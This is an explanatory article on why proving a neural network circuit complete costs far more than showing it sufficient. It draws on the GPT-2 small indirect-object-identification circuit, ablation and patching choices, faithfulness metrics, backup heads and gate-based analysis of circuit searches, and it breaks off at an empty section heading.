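# Why proving a neural network circuit complete costs more than showing it sufficient

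## What a circuit claim says and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to reconstruct the computation inside a neural network, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Much of this work concerns circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers claim produce a particular behaviour. Researchers may claim that a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it still produces the behaviour after an experimenter switches off everything else. They may also claim that it is complete, meaning that it contains everything the network uses for the behaviour, or would use if some of the usual parts failed.

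An experimenter can test whether a circuit is sufficient by measuring one set of components, but testing whether it is complete requires searching through all the sets that could be removed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit with 26 components. Checking how well this circuit works by itself takes two measurements. A full test of its completeness takes two measurements for each of 2²⁶ sets, or about 67 million sets.

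### The model and the task

The networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's best guess at the next token.

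Later components take their input from the outputs of earlier ones, so one can draw the whole model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a sub-graph. Researchers choose whether a node is a single neuron, an attention head or an entire layer. This choice affects how much work every test takes, because each additional node doubles the number of possible subsets.

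GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. It is very small by present standards, but it remains a common test case because researchers have examined one of its circuits more thoroughly than most. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses the published groups of heads as its reference circuit. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the same circuit to check results from models roughly a hundred times larger, because other researchers had already established what each head does.

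The behaviour in question is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated their test sentences from 15 templates, with names from a list of 100 English first names. A three-step procedure solves the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard the name that occurs twice (John).
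3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The model's score on a sentence is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. F is the average of this difference over the test sentences. For the intact model M, F(M) is 3.56, and a difference of that size gives the right name odds of about 35 to 1 over the wrong one.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. The subtraction cancels the effect of components that merely raise the score of any name. A component's contribution also changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount whatever the rest of the model is doing, whereas it can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. However, the difference can also grow because the wrong answer's logit fell, so a patch that damages the model may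 look like an improvement. They therefore advise checking the two logits separately as well.

### Ablation, patching and the unit of cost

To learn what a component contributes, an experimenter ablates it, replacing its output with something that carries no information about the task. The crudest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They instead replaced each output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name is in a given position, but not which name it is or that one name occurs twice.

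Substituting a component's average output can also give later components an input unlike any they received in training. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with a circle. If a component's normal outputs all lie on the circumference, their mean lies at the centre, far from any normal output. Some researchers prefer to substitute the component's actual output on one unrelated sentence.

This last method is a form of activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its components' outputs, then runs it on a second prompt, replacing a chosen component's output with the saved one. The change in the logit difference measures what the component carries. Noising means putting corrupted outputs into a clean run to see what breaks, and denoising means putting clean outputs into a corrupted run to see what recovers.

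Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions of patching are not symmetric. They imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the behaviour, because its clean output already reflects what the head copied. The neuron is thus sufficient to restore the answer, but it is not the whole circuit. A test of a circuit's sufficiency is more demanding. Researchers leave the circuit running, ablate everything outside it, and check whether the behaviour survives.

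Computing time depends on the hardware, so the natural unit of work is the evaluation, which is one measurement of F over the test prompts with one chosen set of components ablated. Each evaluation requires running the model once for every prompt, and its result is an estimate. The error in that estimate matters more when the claim draws a finer distinction. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, asked whether any small set of heads in six GPT-2 models exceeded a threshold of success on IOI. With scores from 100 prompts, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the rate was still 16%.

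### The 26-head circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the altered output of a head reaches only selected later components. One sweep over the model takes at most 144 measurements, one per head. In the first sweep, they found three heads that push the model's output directly towards the right name. In the next, they looked for heads that influence where those three attend, and they continued in this way back to the early layers. This gave them seven classes of heads. The numbers in the table give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

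| Class | Number | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Previous token | 2 | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repetition by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
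| Name mover | 3 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

In the example sentence, duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record the first one's position. Induction heads reach the same result indirectly, by attending from the second "John" to the word after the first, where previous token heads have stored information about the name. At the end of the sentence, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this signal and pass it to the name movers. The signal causes the name movers, which would otherwise attend to both names, to attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it.

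Wang and colleagues never ablated the MLPs when they tested the circuit, so "the circuit alone" means 26 attention heads together with every MLP in the model. When they ablated all the MLPs except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1 and the model favoured the wrong name. Later tests can therefore show only whether the circuit is complete as a list of attention heads. Those tests are also specific to position, because the list ties each head to the position in the sentence where it does its work. The list covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs in the model.

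### Four claims about a circuit

Let M be the model, C the circuit, and K a set of C's components. C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model without K. F(∅) is the score after the experimenter ablates every head.

| Claim | In symbols | What it takes to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | F(C) is close to F(M) | One set |
| Necessity | F(M∖C) is close to F(∅) | One set |
| Completeness | For every K within C, F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) | Every set K, 2²⁶ of them for 26 heads |
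| Minimality | For every component v in C there is a K, not containing v, for which F(C∖K) changes markedly once v goes too | One suitable K for each component |

Wang and colleagues measure sufficiency, which they call faithfulness, as the gap between the circuit's score F(C) and the full model's score F(M). Their circuit reaches 87% of the model's score. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) calls a circuit necessary if ablating it from the full model removes the behaviour. Neither property implies the other. For example, a component that performs one indispensable step of a longer computation is necessary but not sufficient.

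A circuit is complete if it and the model still perform alike after any set K of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The gap between their two scores is the incompleteness score of K. Sufficiency and necessity are special cases of this definition. When K is empty, it compares F(C) with F(M), which is the sufficiency test. When K is the whole circuit, it compares F(∅) with F(M∖C), which is the necessity test. Together, these tests cover only two of the 67 million possible sets, the smallest and the largest.

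A single set K with a large incompleteness score disproves completeness, but small scores on any number of sets leave the claim open as long as other sets remain untested. Minimality differs in that a single K is enough to show that a given component matters, while failure to find such a K proves little unless the search was exhaustive. In practice, many researchers claim much less. Heimersheim and Nanda note that circuit studies typically test only whether a set of components suffices, without claiming that it is the smallest such set.

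Completeness is defined only in terms of removing components that belong to the circuit, so a complete circuit can still omit components that affect the answer. Suppose two heads outside the circuit always cancel each other out, one raising the score of the right name and the other lowering it by the same amount. No choice of K would reveal them, although both affect the answer. Under Chang and Bergen's broader criterion, a complete circuit must include every part that affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model, where any combination of components may be removed. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this means 2¹⁴⁴ versions, a number with 44 digits. Chang and Bergen acknowledge that such a test is often intractable and propose necessity and sufficiency as weaker substitutes.

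Other papers use "complete" more loosely. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the IOI criteria to a newer and larger model. It calls its circuit complete within the relevant layers after a set of 189 heads, running alone, outperformed the intact model. Because this result covers only one set of heads, it supports sufficiency under the definitions above, not completeness.

### Two routes joined by OR

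Wang and colleagues use an imaginary model to explain why completeness needs a separate test. The model contains two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, which share no components. Each sub-circuit fails if any of its components fails. The model combines their results with a logical OR, so it answers correctly as long as at least one of them works. F is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is not.

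Suppose a researcher proposes C₁ as the circuit. Running alone, it scores 1, the same as the full model, so it passes the sufficiency test. But it is not necessary, because the model without C₁ still has C₂ and also scores 1. C₁ fails the completeness test because it omits C₂. When K equals C₁, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0 while the model scores 1, the largest possible gap. The same argument applies to C₂, and only the union of the two is complete.

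The union also shows why the definition of minimality needs the set K. Removing any one component from the union changes nothing, because the other chain still produces the answer, so a test that removes one component at a time would make every component look superfluous. If the researcher first removes C₂ and then removes one component of C₁, the score drops from 1 to 0. Searching for such a circuit by patching one component at a time can miss components for a similar reason. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that noising either input of an OR gate has no effect, while denoising either one restores the output. The reverse is true of an AND gate.

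A recent textbook-style treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The ablation test would catch the error about C₁ with a single evaluation.

Real networks are unlikely to be as simple as the imaginary model. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, though they think redundancy is more likely within a narrow task such as IOI. In the imaginary model, every non-empty K exposes the missing route, so the first attempt succeeds. In a real circuit, the gap may appear only when a particular combination of heads is removed. If that combination had five heads out of 26, the researcher would have to find one set among the 65,780 of that size, without knowing that the size was five.

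He and colleagues measured how this difference in logical form affects the number of interventions needed to test claims about a circuit's size. They tested seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and counted each intervention on one pair of prompts separately, a much smaller unit than an evaluation. Showing that at most a given number of heads suffices requires finding only one set that works, and they certified 220 of 223 such claims with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Showing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads of a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

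## Showing that a circuit is sufficient

Wang and colleagues tested whether the IOI circuit is sufficient in four steps:

1. Choose the test prompts and the score. They used their generated IOI sentences and the logit difference.
2. Choose a reference distribution, meaning the set of sentences that supplies the replacement values. Theirs had the same templates as the test prompts but three unrelated names. Run the model on these sentences and save each head's average output at each position.
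3. Run the model on the test prompts, overwriting every head outside C with its saved average. Heads in C receive their average too at any position where the circuit does not use them. The mean logit difference is F(C).
4. Run the intact model on the same test prompts to obtain F(M), and compare the two.

Steps 3 and 4 take one evaluation each. Step 2 adds a pass over the reference sentences, but later tests can reuse the saved averages. The size of the circuit does not affect the amount of computation, because overwriting 118 heads takes the same run of the model as overwriting one. Comparing several candidate circuits takes only one new evaluation for each, since F(M) stays the same.

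The full model's score, F(M), is 3.56, and the 26-head circuit's score, F(C), is 3.10. The gap is 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's score. The isolated circuit favours the right name by about 22 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 for the intact model.

Researchers have no agreed pass mark. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the model's performance, but it measures recovery on a slightly different scale. So does *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Both subtract the score of a fully ablated model:

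Faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

An empty circuit then scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The two scales agree if the fully ablated model gives both names equal logits. If the right name's logit were still higher by 1, the IOI circuit would recover 2.10 out of a possible 2.56, or 82%, and miss the 85% mark.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit, which they call naive. Its 13 heads are the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous token heads, two of the induction heads and two of the duplicate token heads. It omits the full circuit's other 13 heads, including all eight backup name movers and both negative name movers. Its gap is 0.1, less than a quarter of the full circuit's, probably because the negative name movers lower the score of the right name, while the backups contribute little as long as the name movers work. Anyone choosing between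 the two circuits by faithfulness alone would pick the smaller one, although it is much easier to prove incomplete.

### How the ablation moves the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher makes when designing such a test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to overwrite whole components, the connections between them, or entire paths
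- what value to substitute
- at which token positions to do so
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. It then repeated the IOI test with several of those choices changed. Its online summary, which has the same title, gives more figures.

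| Choice | Original IOI test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of ablation | Heads | Connections between heads | Rises to nearly 150% on average |
| Replacement value | Average output | Output on a single other sentence | Falls |
| Token positions | Circuit tied to particular positions | No distinction between positions | Falls |
| Reference sentences | A handful per template | More | Rises |
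| Order of averaging | Ratio of the two averages | Average of the ratios | Rises substantially |

In the first row, the circuit that Wang and colleagues tested differs from the one they described. They described a set of heads with particular connections between them, but they ablated only heads, so every later component could still read the output of every head in the circuit. For example, the name movers could read the previous token heads directly, although the described circuit has no such connection. When Miller and colleagues removed the extra connections, the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the intact model does.

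A score above 100% is therefore also a failure of faithfulness. It suggests that the circuit lacks something that normally holds the answer back. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied how a small model reads sentences that initially mislead the reader. Their circuits consisted of features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network extracts from the model. One circuit of 155 features scored only 20%, and another of 65 features scored 348%. They took both scores as a sign that important features were missing.

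The replacement value matters because an average leaves later components without information about the names, whereas an output from another sentence gives them information about the wrong names. Miller and colleagues saw this difference when studying a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. The model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing, when they replaced everything in it with averages, but it was never right when they used outputs from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport.

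Averages over only a few sentences carry some information about particular names. Miller and colleagues suggest that these noisy averages push the model towards specific wrong answers, which would explain why the score rises as the reference set grows. They estimate that the original test used around seven sentences per template, and they report in their online summary that about four are enough to reproduce the 87% figure.

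The last row of the table concerns how the ratio is averaged across prompts. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 3 to 3.5, or 86%. The ratios for the separate prompts are 67% and 200%, which average 133%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the averages. Averaging the separate ratios gives much more weight to prompts on which the intact model's logit difference is close to zero, and on a few of these the ratio is tens of thousands of percent.

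More careful measurement can correct some of these discrepancies. If a circuit consists of connections at particular positions, a researcher should ablate connections at those positions. But there is often no correct replacement value, because the value partly determines what the circuit has to do. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* describes a hypothetical part of the model whose output is the same on every prompt in the task. Replacing that output with zero may ruin the result, while replacing it with the part's output on another prompt changes nothing. The circuit would therefore appear to need this part when tested with zeros but not when tested with resampled outputs.

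Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from known code, so the right answer was known. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which does not vary between inputs, so resampling it changes nothing. An earlier comparison had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit because the model needs it under zero ablation. But the three automated search methods it tested used resampled outputs or an approximation to them, and all three appeared to perform poorly. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit by resampling and ran all three methods on connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

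The same applies to IOI. Averages over sentences with the same grammar preserve the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zeros remove that information, so a circuit that passes under zero ablation must also contain the heads that predict that a name comes next. In the discussion below their summary, Miller and colleagues agreed with a reader that averages over ordinary web text should have much the same effect as zeros.

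Newer studies have found the same sensitivity in other models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resampled outputs to find its circuits. Under mean ablation, circuits for completing a Python function's documentation had zero accuracy in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity increases with the number of connections ablated. That would be a problem for anyone who wants small circuits, since testing a smaller circuit means ablating more of the model.

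In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how much connections outside a circuit can raise its measured accuracy. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D" and later has to continue "A B C" with "D". They searched for circuits repeatedly and identified a core of connections shared across all five test conditions. When they kept only those connections, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. When they also kept every other outgoing connection of the same components, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The difference was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest.

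The looser test raised the score in the Pythia models but lowered it in the IOI circuit. The extra connections evidently help in some cases and hinder in others, so no fixed correction can convert one test's score into the other's.

Another difficulty is that automated searches can exploit whatever ablation the researcher chooses. A reader commenting on the online post *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* argues that in a very large network, a search can obtain almost any result from very few components just by ablating important components whose effects happen to cancel. The reader recommends ablating components partially or at random, which makes such cancellations harder to find.

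Some researchers have instead judged a new circuit by how much it overlaps with one already in the literature. This requires no evaluations, but it is a poor substitute for measuring faithfulness. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared two search methods whose circuits shared most of their components with known ones, and one method's circuits were still less faithful than the other's.

### Causal scrubbing

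Researchers at Redwood Research introduced a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It starts from a hypothesis about what each part of the circuit does, then changes the parts' inputs in ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. Miller and colleagues give the example of a component that supposedly detects whether a number is even. The experimenter replaces its output with the output it gives for another even number. If the model's answer changes, the component was passing on more than whether the number is even.

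Causal scrubbing is stricter than ordinary ablation in two ways. It resamples outputs inside the circuit as well as outside it, so it tests what the circuit's heads do as well as which heads they are. It also treats every path from input to output separately. In ordinary ablation, all later components receive the same output from a head, but in causal scrubbing a head can pass its normal output along the paths the hypothesis names and a resampled output along the others. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of the 12 heads in each of the 12 layers or skip the layer, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths through attention heads alone. Miller and colleagues left this kind of test out of their experiments because it is so often intractable.

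One of the discoverers of the IOI circuit later ran a simplified version of this test on it, resampling only the paths outside the circuit, using outputs from sentences with the same template but different names. In the first experiment, paths between the circuit's heads could pass through any MLP, as in the original paper, which had not studied MLPs. The model kept a logit difference of 1.85, about 50% of its usual score. The second experiment allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, plus MLPs at a few specified places, mainly where information about the names enters. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the usual score.

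In both experiments, the standard deviation over the 100 test sentences was 2.13, larger than the average. If the scores in the second experiment followed a bell curve, the model would have preferred the wrong name on about a third of the sentences. But this variation does not account for the drop from 87%, because with 100 sentences the standard error of the average is only about 0.2.

The same discoverer gave two reasons for the drop. Replacing outputs with resampled ones did more damage than replacing them with averages, and the test kept paths rather than heads, so the name movers no longer received signals by routes that the circuit did not list. He still thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but concluded that many other paths also matter and that the original score had made the explanation look better than it was. That seems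 fair, because the 26 heads account for most of the behaviour when they can communicate freely (87%), but the listed connections account for much less of it (22%).

### Which prompts the result covers

An average can also hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the individual IOI scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, even with the ablation held fixed. The circuit scored consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("John and Mary", then "John") than when it came second ("Mary and John", then "John"). They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

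uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, went looking for the worst cases. They compared the circuit's probabilities for every possible next token with the model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They combined 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 sentences that supplied the replacement outputs, which made a million pairs. The average divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. Many of the worst pairs involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, and they suspect that components outside the circuit become active in those sentences.

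This test is stricter than the original one because the replacement sentences could mention a different place and object, and the divergence counts a change in the probability of any word, even if the model still ranks the right name first. A circuit can still do reasonably well on it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso applied the test to another GPT-2 small circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The circuit's largest divergence was 5.31, and even in its ten worst cases its top prediction matched the model's.

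They also calculated how many random samples such a check requires. With 1,049 samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, takes about 31,000 samples. Each sample needs only one prompt and one replacement sentence, so these sample sizes are practical. But the bounds apply only to prompts drawn from the same distribution, and they allow a small fraction of exceptions. A guarantee for every possible input is much harder to obtain.

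*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) changes the prompts so that the three-step procedure for IOI no longer gives an answer. Its DoubleIO prompts add a sentence that repeats the right name. After John and Mary go to the store, for example, a sentence about Mary being happy comes before the part about John and the drink. TripleIO prompts add another sentence that mentions Mary a third time. In both types, discarding every repeated name leaves none. In TripleIO, discarding only the most frequent name leaves John, which is the wrong answer. The researchers tested 200 prompts of each type.

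| Prompts | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model does worse on the altered prompts, although on DoubleIO it still ranks the right name higher about 89% of the time. The circuit's performance hardly seems to change on TripleIO, where it far outperforms the model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit contains a path into the duplicate token heads from the second "John" but none from the second "Mary", because the original sentences had no second "Mary". The ablation therefore removes the information that Mary's name is also repeated. The remaining signal always marks John as the name to suppress, which is correct for every prompt. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between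 the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mostly to "John".

The circuit can do the task on all three types of prompt, which would be enough if sufficiency meant only that, but on two of them it doesn't correctly explain how the model does the task. Nainani and colleagues are still fairly optimistic, because when they searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original heads again and only had to add connections from the extra tokens. This suggests that the list of heads carries over to new prompts better than the list of connections does.

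An informal test from August 2026 repeated the right name in a less conspicuous way. It compared prompts such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with otherwise identical prompts about "Cedar Park". Over 128 pairs, the extra "Mary" lowered the model's logit difference by only 0.23 on average. The right name had the higher logit in 94.5% of cases with the extra "Mary" and 95.4% without it. The duplicate token heads directed more than half of their attention from the second "Mary" to the first, but the S-inhibition heads mostly continued to attend to "John".

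In the intact model, then, detecting that a name occurs twice is not enough to suppress it. Something else must help determine which repeated name the S-inhibition heads act on, and the three-step procedure does not include it. DoubleIO lowered the model's score by 1.37, about six times as much, so the repeated name's role in the sentence may be one factor. The test involved no ablation or patching, so it cannot identify the components responsible.

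Repeating the sufficiency test under different conditions still takes little compute. A researcher could ablate heads or connections, replace their outputs with averages or resampled outputs, and either distinguish positions or not, which gives eight versions of the ablation. Running each version on the original, DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts would take 24 evaluations of the circuit and three of the full model. But the results could easily disagree, as the published ones do, and they would not cover a fourth type of prompt. Sufficiency can therefore be shown with little compute only for a stated set of prompts and a stated ablation.

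## Backup components and parallel routes

A circuit can pass all of these tests even when the model has another route to the same answer. A sufficiency test ablates everything outside the circuit, so it cannot show what the rest of the model can do. Ablating the outside components one at a time in the intact model reveals little more, because the circuit still produces the answer. To find the other route, a researcher has to ablate the circuit and then examine the rest of the model.

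### Finding the backup name movers

Each class in the IOI circuit contained several heads doing similar work, which made Wang and colleagues wonder whether they had missed some. They checked by simultaneously ablating all three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4.

They then repeated their path patching sweep with the name movers still ablated, measuring how strongly each remaining head directly pushed the output towards one name or the other. Several heads that had pushed only slightly towards the right name in the intact model now pushed towards it most strongly. The negative name movers also helped make up for the loss, because they now pushed less strongly against the right name, and one of them, head 10.7, pushed towards it.

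Some of the heads that supported the right name after the ablation were S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit. Of the others, Wang and colleagues kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2% and called them backup name movers. They describe this cut-off as arbitrary and report that the exact choice of heads has little effect on how the circuit behaves.

Wang and colleagues examined what each of the eight backup heads does in the intact model and found that only four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and copy much as a name mover does. Two more (10.2 and 11.9) attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Heads 11.2 and 9.7 both favour "John"; 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second. It is not obvious why these last two heads should help when the name movers are missing, and Wang and colleagues left both the cause and the mechanism of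 the compensation open.

The second sweep took at most 141 measurements, one for each remaining head. It was harder to know which heads to ablate beforehand. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, and a sweep after ablating each set would take about 69 million measurements. Wang and colleagues needed only one of those sweeps because they already knew that three particular heads did the same job. A researcher who had not yet worked out what the heads do would not have known which set to ablate.

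### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, offer a more general account of which routes a search will miss. They describe a circuit as a combination of gates. In each gate, several senders (A₁, A₂ and so on) feed one receiver (B), and there are three ways in which the receiver can depend on them:

- In an AND gate, B is active only if all the senders are.
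- In an OR gate, B is active if at least one sender is.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender adds its own contribution to B.

They built each gate into a tiny transformer with two attention heads as the senders. Each head outputs 1, except that A₂ outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate, and ablation sets a head's output to zero. The receiver then takes these values:

| A₁ | A₂ | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
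| Working | Working | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Working | Ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablated | Working | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ablated | Ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row, where everything works, and ablates one sender. Denoising starts from the bottom row and restores one. The change in the receiver's value is all that the experimenter sees:

| Intervention | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
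| Noising A₁ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Noising A₂ | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Denoising A₁ | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Denoising A₂ | 0 | +1 | +1.5 |

Noising and denoising both recover every sender of an ADDER gate. Noising also recovers every sender of an AND gate but can miss senders of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Most automated circuit searches use noising, so they are prone to missing parallel routes.

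How much of an OR gate a search misses depends on the type of search. ACDC, a greedy search, tries removing each connection in turn and leaves it out if the output hardly changes. If it tries A₁ first, the output hardly changes because A₂ still works, so A₁ stays out. Removing A₂ then changes the output a lot, so ACDC keeps A₂. If it tries A₂ first, it keeps A₁ instead. Edge Pruning, which adjusts the strength of all the connections together while limiting their number, also keeps only one of the two, and its starting values determine which. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others stay in place. It finds neither, because each looks unimportant as long as the other works.

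In a search for a small, faithful circuit, keeping the second sender adds size without improving faithfulness. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all the connections of every AND and ADDER gate but only one connection from each OR gate. They prove this for each gate separately, with the receiver connected directly to the output.

Chen and colleagues also ask which connections a researcher must remove to do the most damage to the model. Removing one connection from each AND gate is enough, but the researcher must remove every connection from the OR and ADDER gates. They follow several other recent papers in calling this second property completeness, but it is closer to necessity.

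Suppose A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate, and the gates' outputs are added together. The model has six connections, counting the two into the final sum. The smallest faithful circuit has five, since it can leave out either A₃ or A₄. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage also has five, but it leaves out A₁ or A₂ instead. A circuit needs all six connections to have both properties and show how the model combines its parts.

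### Searching in both directions

Chen and colleagues address this problem by measuring each connection twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and adding the two effects. This roughly doubles the computation needed for a search, but it takes far less computation than trying combinations of connections. Comparing separate noising and denoising circuits also sorts the connections by gate type. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates.

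The sorting depends on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, it will include some ADDER connections that the other search left out, and these will be mistaken for AND connections. Chen and colleagues tested this with a noising circuit of 100 connections and denoising circuits of 60 to 140. They found that the errors were acceptably small when the two circuits were about the same size, so they used equal sizes throughout. This is a reasonable working rule, but a model may not have as many AND connections as OR connections.

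They tested the method on GPT-2 small with three tasks: IOI, choosing a later year, and making a pronoun agree with its noun. For each task they ran ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning and compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was greatest for EAP, as expected, because EAP finds no OR connections by noising.

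They also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 5,000 connections, two noising circuits from Edge Pruning disagreed on about 510 more connections than two combined circuits did. The difference was 127 for ACDC and about 15 for EAP. This fits the idea that noising searches choose arbitrarily among the inputs to an OR gate. But consistency is weak evidence of completeness, because a search can miss the same connections every time. EAP's noising circuits varied little even though EAP misses OR gates entirely.

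With ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method's advantage hard to demonstrate, and they see its main contribution as theoretical. The result also shows that a faithfulness score reveals little about parallel routes, because circuits that contain different amounts of an OR gate can score almost the same.

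Chen and colleagues matched the connections to the known classes of IOI heads and found that OR gates mostly joined heads of the same class. For instance, several induction heads fed the same S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads fed the same backup name mover. AND gates tended to combine heads with different functions, such as the duplicate token heads and previous token heads that feed an induction head. The three name movers fed the output through an ADDER gate.

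The backup name movers do not fit neatly into this scheme. In all three gates, adding a working sender can raise the receiver's value or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. A backup head contributes less when the name movers are present, so describing it requires some form of NOT, even if the model as a whole behaves like an OR gate.

Denoising works on the toy OR gate because both senders are active in the clean run, so copying either one's output into a corrupted run restores the answer. If a backup head is idle in the clean run, however, copying its output into a corrupted run changes little. Noising or denoising that head on its own could therefore miss it. Wang and colleagues found the backups because they had already ablated the name movers.

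### Self-repair in other models

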